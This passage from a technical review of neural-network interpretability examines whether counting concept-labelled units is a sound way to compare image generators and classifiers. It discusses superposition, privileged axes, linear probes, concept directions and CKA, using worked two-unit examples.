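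*CoSy* cannot test an ordinary GAN because it doesn't take images as input. With a text-to-image generator, you can use the label directly as the prompt, much as Surkov and colleagues did with their learned features.

### Low overlap and unlabelled units

Even with all these corrections, the labels may not be worth comparing. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, which is sceptical of the whole approach, argues that the agreement between units and concepts is weak. It cites the low IoU scores and notes that only a small fraction of the units in ResNet, the classifier with the most labelled units in the 2017 work, pass the 4% cutoff. It adds that only about a quarter of the listed concepts match any unit, while up to 37 units share the concept "airplane".

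The low scores are the weaker part of this criticism. Small masks limit IoU, as the ceiling shows. For generators, the segmentation model's own agreement with human outlines also averages only 23.4% for objects. The living-room generator's sofa unit scored 29% against that model's outlines, which is hardly poor by this standard, although the model probably does better on sofas than on its average class. People who looked at that generator's units accepted 149 of the 154 automatic labels they rated, so a label can make sense even when its IoU is modest.

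The human check is less reassuring about unlabelled units. Workers could use any words, not just those on the concept list, but they still agreed on a description for only 201 of the 512 units (39%). A better list might let the method label the 47 units that people could name and it could not, but it would not obviously help with the 311 units on which the workers did not agree.

The paper also objects that labelled units may have little effect on a network's output, citing a follow-up study of classifiers in which removing units lowered accuracy on the affected class by around 8% on average. The 2020 experiments of Bau and colleagues partly address this objection. For each of 365 scene classes, they removed the 20 units that mattered most to it, and average accuracy at telling that class from the others fell to 53.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They chose these units by their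 effect, not their labels, but units that were important to many classes also tended to match concepts better. The sceptical paper calls *GAN Dissection* a strong step in the right direction because it tests how changing the units affects the picture.

The 311 unnamed units are the larger problem for comparisons. Two generators could have identical labels on the units that people can name but differ in everything the rest of the layer does, and counting labelled units would not show the difference.

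## Whether single units are the right thing to compare

Counting labelled units assumes that each concept a generator represents has a unit more or less to itself. But a layer can spread a concept over several units, so one generator may have fewer labelled units than another even when both layers contain the same information.

### Two concepts in two units

Suppose that a layer has two units and carries two signals, a for sofas and b for lamps. In generator A, each signal has its own unit. In generator B, the units carry

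$$u_1 = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}.$$

B has lost nothing, because

$$a = \frac{u_1+u_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad b = \frac{u_1-u_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

The next layer computes weighted sums anyway, so it can recover both signals and draw the same pictures as A.

The units of A and B get different labels. Suppose a and b vary independently along the same bell curve, sofas occupy the 10% of positions where a is highest, lamps occupy the 10% where b is highest, and each unit's mask also covers 10% of positions. Each unit of A then has an IoU of 1 with its concept. In B, the first unit scores 0.31 with both sofas and lamps, and the second scores 0.31 with sofas and almost 0 with lamps. Since 0.31 is well above the 2018 cutoff of 0.05, both units could be labeled "sofa", and lamps would then be missing from B's list of concepts.

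The details depend on the signals. If a and b were either on or off and never overlapped, the second unit would match sofas perfectly, because subtracting b pushes the lamps below the threshold, but still no unit would cleanly match lamps.

The more concepts a unit mixes, the less well it matches each one. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, show that when a unit mixes n unrelated concepts equally, its correlation with each is only 1/√n. The IoU column below uses the same assumptions as the sofa and lamp example.

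| Concepts in the unit | Correlation with each | IoU with each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Unrelated unit | 0 | 0.05 |

Ablation results are equally confusing. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* proposes two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept: the part is active when the concept is present, and removing it takes away what the concept does in the model. If we set B's first unit to zero, the recovered sofa signal becomes (a − b)/2 and the recovered lamp signal becomes (b − a)/2. Both signals are damaged, so the unit has no separate role for either object. But the paper allows a "part" to be a combination of variables, and the sum of the two units meets both conditions for sofas, even though neither unit does alone.

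### More concepts than units

In superposition, a layer represents more concepts than it has units. This can work because most concepts are absent from most pictures. For example, cats and cars rarely appear together, so one unit can respond to both with little confusion, while the pattern across other units shows which of the two is present. Superposition produces polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things, but finding one doesn't prove superposition. Both of Generator B's units are polysemantic, even though B has as many units as concepts.

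When there are more concepts than units, a fixed weighted sum no longer recovers every signal exactly. Recovery is still possible if only a few concepts are active at once and their patterns are distinct enough. Longon and colleagues prove that under such conditions, an exact recovery method would extract the same concepts from two networks that mix them differently.

Comparing units directly can miss that two networks store the same concepts. Suppose one network's units pair the concepts as (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on, while the other's pair them as (2, 3), (4, 5) and so on. Each unit then shares one concept with its best match in the other network, so even the best matches correlate at only 0.5.

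Longon and colleagues tested this with small networks that compress 64 artificial concepts, each present 10% of the time, into 8, 16 or 32 units. They trained two networks of each size from different random starts. With 32 units, both networks represented nearly all 64 concepts but distributed them differently across their units, and almost no unit had a counterpart in the other network with a correlation above 0.5. When the researchers compared sparse autoencoder features instead of units, agreement rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 units. It fell for those with 8, probably because each could represent only a few concepts and the two networks represented different ones.

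The results for full-sized image classifiers were less consistent. Agreement between two vision transformers rose in both layers tested. Between two ResNet50s, it rose in a deep layer but fell in an intermediate one, possibly because the units there were already fairly clean and the autoencoder's errors outweighed its benefits. Nobody knows the true concepts in these networks, and Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoders may have constructed new representations instead of separating existing ones.

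Superposition may not affect all units equally. Dravid and colleagues found that the units large models share become more selective as the models grow, while the other units still respond to a mix of concepts.

### Rotating the axes

Generator B is a rotated and reflected version of A, so its two units are new axes for the same two-dimensional space. If every set of axes were equally good, the axes that training happened to produce would be meaningless, and so would their labels.

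In a 2017 test on classifiers, randomly rotated axes matched fewer concepts than the original units did. Rotation loses no information, so the labels must depend on the units' particular directions as well as on the information represented.

A random rotation is a weak baseline, however. In a layer of 512 units, each rotated axis mixes all the units, with a typical weight of 1/√512, or about 0.04, on each. Nearly any axes that concentrate concepts even slightly would do better. The experiment shows that units match concepts better than random directions do, but some other set of directions could do better still.

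The likely reason that units are special is that networks apply their nonlinear functions to one unit at a time. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, start from a network without such functions. If its two layers have weights $W_1$ and $W_2$, then for any rotation O,

$$W_2 W_1 x = (W_2 O^{-1})(O W_1)\,x.$$

The second layer can undo the rotation completely, so the units between the two layers could point in any direction.

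A ReLU breaks this symmetry. If (a, b) is (1, 3) at one position and (0, 4) at another, all four values pass through a ReLU unchanged in generator A. In B, the first unit is 2.83 at both positions, and the second is −1.41 at the first position and −2.83 at the other. The ReLU turns both negative values into zero, so later layers receive the same pair of values from both positions.

Brown and colleagues checked whether training can repair such damage. They took a small convolutional classifier with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They rotated the first layer's values before the nonlinear function, froze that layer and retrained the rest. They then did the same with the second layer, and so on through the network. Accuracy fell substantially, about as much as when they gave the frozen layers random, untrained weights. The later layers of this classifier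 therefore could not adapt to arbitrary axes.

### Whether networks settle on the same axes

Axes can matter within each network but still differ between networks. To compare axes across networks, Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, pair the units of two networks so that the average correlation between partners is as high as possible. If the layers differ in size, a unit can split its match among several partners. Khosla and Williams then rotate one network's axes in steps, from no rotation to a fully random one, and recompute the score at each step.

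The score fell steadily as rotation increased, in both early and late layers. This held for classifiers with different random initializations, for two architectures, and for training on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100. Units in separate networks are therefore more alike than randomly rotated axes would be.

The result could in principle come from many weak resemblances between units. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026) therefore allowed poorly matched units to remain unpaired in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*. Even when they kept only the best-matched units, rotation lowered the score between two ResNet-18 classifiers at every depth. They also generated the image that most strongly activates each unit. These images were nearly identical for pairs in the top 10% of matches and clearly different for pairs in the bottom 10%.

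Brown and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion. In their classifiers, the average match between units hardly improved as the networks became wider, and for all but the narrowest networks, two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones. This is compatible with Khosla and Williams's finding that units agree better than rotated axes do, because units can do so and still be far from identical. When two networks had the same first two blocks, both frozen, their later units matched much better.

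*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (Srivastava, Williams and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the shared axes help performance. The team trained 180 classifiers on CIFAR-10, rewarding some for matching the units of a reference network and others for avoiding a match. The matching networks were more accurate at every layer tested, and the gap was larger at deeper layers. But the match score depends on what a layer represents as well as on its axes, so the networks trained to avoid a match may also have lost useful information. A fairer test would hold that information constant and penalise only matching axes.

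Brains show a similar pattern. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports axes that are consistent between people, between artificial networks, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input. It also finds that such axes need fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proposes an explanation, in which the constraints of a hard task are enough to push different networks towards the same axes.

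Evidence for privileged axes does not guarantee that each axis corresponds to a single concept. Units in two networks could respond to the same mixture of cats and cars, so they would match perfectly but each need two labels. Longon and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. The evidence therefore supports comparing units by their activity more directly than it supports comparing them by concept labels.

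The artificial networks in these experiments were mostly classifiers, and none was an image generator. The argument about nonlinear functions should also hold for generator layers that apply them unit by unit, including the feed-forward layers of diffusion transformers. It is weaker for a transformer's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, because no such function acts directly on that total.

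### Windows without the window unit

The clearest example of a spread-out code is unit 314 of the kitchen generator. This is the window unit, yet it stays almost inactive in many kitchens with large windows. Bau and colleagues tested it on 800 generated kitchens in which windows covered more than 5% of the picture and 800 in which they did not. It classified 78.2% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, so it got about 350 of the 1,600 wrong.

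Some other part of the layer must carry the information for those windows. The generator may have several clean window units, perhaps for different kinds of window, or it may mix windows with other concepts across many units. Counting labels works well in the first case, because each unit gets its own window label, but gives too low a number in the second. The counterexamples alone don't show which is the case.

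Removal experiments have the same ambiguity. When Bau and colleagues switched off 20 tree units, some trees remained. Those trees could depend on other tree units or on units that mix trees with other concepts.

In the scene classifier VGG-16, Bau and colleagues found that units important to many classes matched concepts better than units important to one class or none. This suggests that units that match a concept well are useful because many classes can share them. For example, a snow unit helps the classifier recognize ski resorts and presumably other winter scenes.

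However, units with no clear meaning still matter. Khosla and Williams note that most hidden units have no obvious meaning and cite earlier work in which such units were important for performance. A small set of important units can also be misleading. In the ski-resort experiment, the 20 most important units were almost enough to recognise ski resorts, but when Bau and colleagues kept only those 20, accuracy over all 365 classes fell from 53.3% to 2.1%. An equivalent test for a generator would remove equal numbers of labelled and unlabelled units, matched for how active they usually are, and compare the damage to the pictures.

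### Probes and concept directions

A linear probe looks for a concept in the whole layer instead of in one unit. Researchers fit weights w and a constant c so that

$$\hat{s} = w^{\top} r + c$$

predicts, from the activations r at a position, whether the concept is there. For sofas in generator B, the right weights are 1/√2 for both units, and the prediction is as good as in A. The model that Radford and colleagues fitted to find windows was a probe of this kind.

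Probes don't measure how many units a concept occupies or whether later layers use the information. A probe can therefore succeed on a property that the generator never varies, as when Yang and colleagues fitted a "railroad" boundary for bedrooms. A probe must also be restricted to a weighted sum, because a sufficiently complex one could find any visible object in any GAN layer by reproducing the rest of the generator.

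Researchers can also intervene along a concept direction v by moving the activations from r to r + λv and seeing what changes in the picture. In generator B, moving along (1/√2, 1/√2) raises the sofa signal by λ and leaves the lamp signal unchanged, while switching on either unit alone would change both signals.

Finding the right direction is harder in practice. A common approach is to subtract the average activations for pictures without sofas from those for pictures with sofas. If lamps usually stand next to sofas, the difference contains some of the lamp signal, and an edit meant to add a sofa may also add a lamp. Probes and directions also cover only the concepts that someone thought to test.

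### Whole-layer similarity

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two layers without choosing concepts or units. Both networks process the same M inputs. Matrix X has one row per input and one column per unit of the first layer, and Y does the same for the second. After subtracting each column's mean, the linear version of CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top} X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert_F},$$

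where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1.

For the two generators, let the columns of X be a and b, scaled to length 1 and uncorrelated. Then Y = XQ, with

$$Q = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both $X^{\top}X$ and $Y^{\top}Y$ are the identity matrix, whose norm is √2, so the denominator is 2. $Y^{\top}X$ equals $Q^{\top}$, which has four entries of size 1/√2, so the numerator is 4 × ½ = 2. CKA is therefore 1, whereas the best pairing of the units has an average correlation of only 0.71. The same calculation gives a CKA of 1 for any rotation.

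The score would also be 1 if a and b stood for shadows and gloss, because the formula doesn't refer to concepts. A concept that covers few pixels or produces weak activity can be absent from one layer with almost no effect on the score. Suppose the lamp signal has a tenth of the variance of the sofa signal, and a third generator carries the sofa signal but no lamp signal. Its CKA with A is 1/√1.01, or about 0.995.

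Ignoring the axes can hide other differences too. Khosla and Williams compared four image classifiers with human brain activity in three visual pathways. Linear prediction, which also ignores rotations, gave much the same ranking for every combination. Matching individual units distinguished convolutional networks from transformers, and it showed that all four classifiers fitted the pathway associated with object recognition better than the other two pathways.

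For generators, CKA has the same practical limitation as unit matching, because the rows of X and Y must refer to the same inputs. Probes, like labels, avoid this problem by relying on a segmentation model.

| Method | Result for generator B | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unit labels | IoU of 0.31 at best | Which concepts on a list have units largely to themselves? |
| Unit matching | Correlation of 0.71 with A's units | Do two models have the same individual units? |
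| Linear probe | Both signals recovered exactly | Can a weighted sum of the units locate a chosen concept? |
| Concept direction | Sofas change and lamps do not | Does moving along this direction change the concept in the picture? |
| CKA | 1.00 with A | Do two layers treat the same inputs as similar or different in the same way? |

Unit labels and linear probes are most informative together. Suppose two GANs draw lamps equally often, but only the first has lamp units. If linear probes locate lamps equally well in both layers, the information is just as accessible in the second GAN but spread over more units. If the probe fails in the second GAN, its layer must still determine where the lamps go, but only the later nonlinear layers can extract that information.
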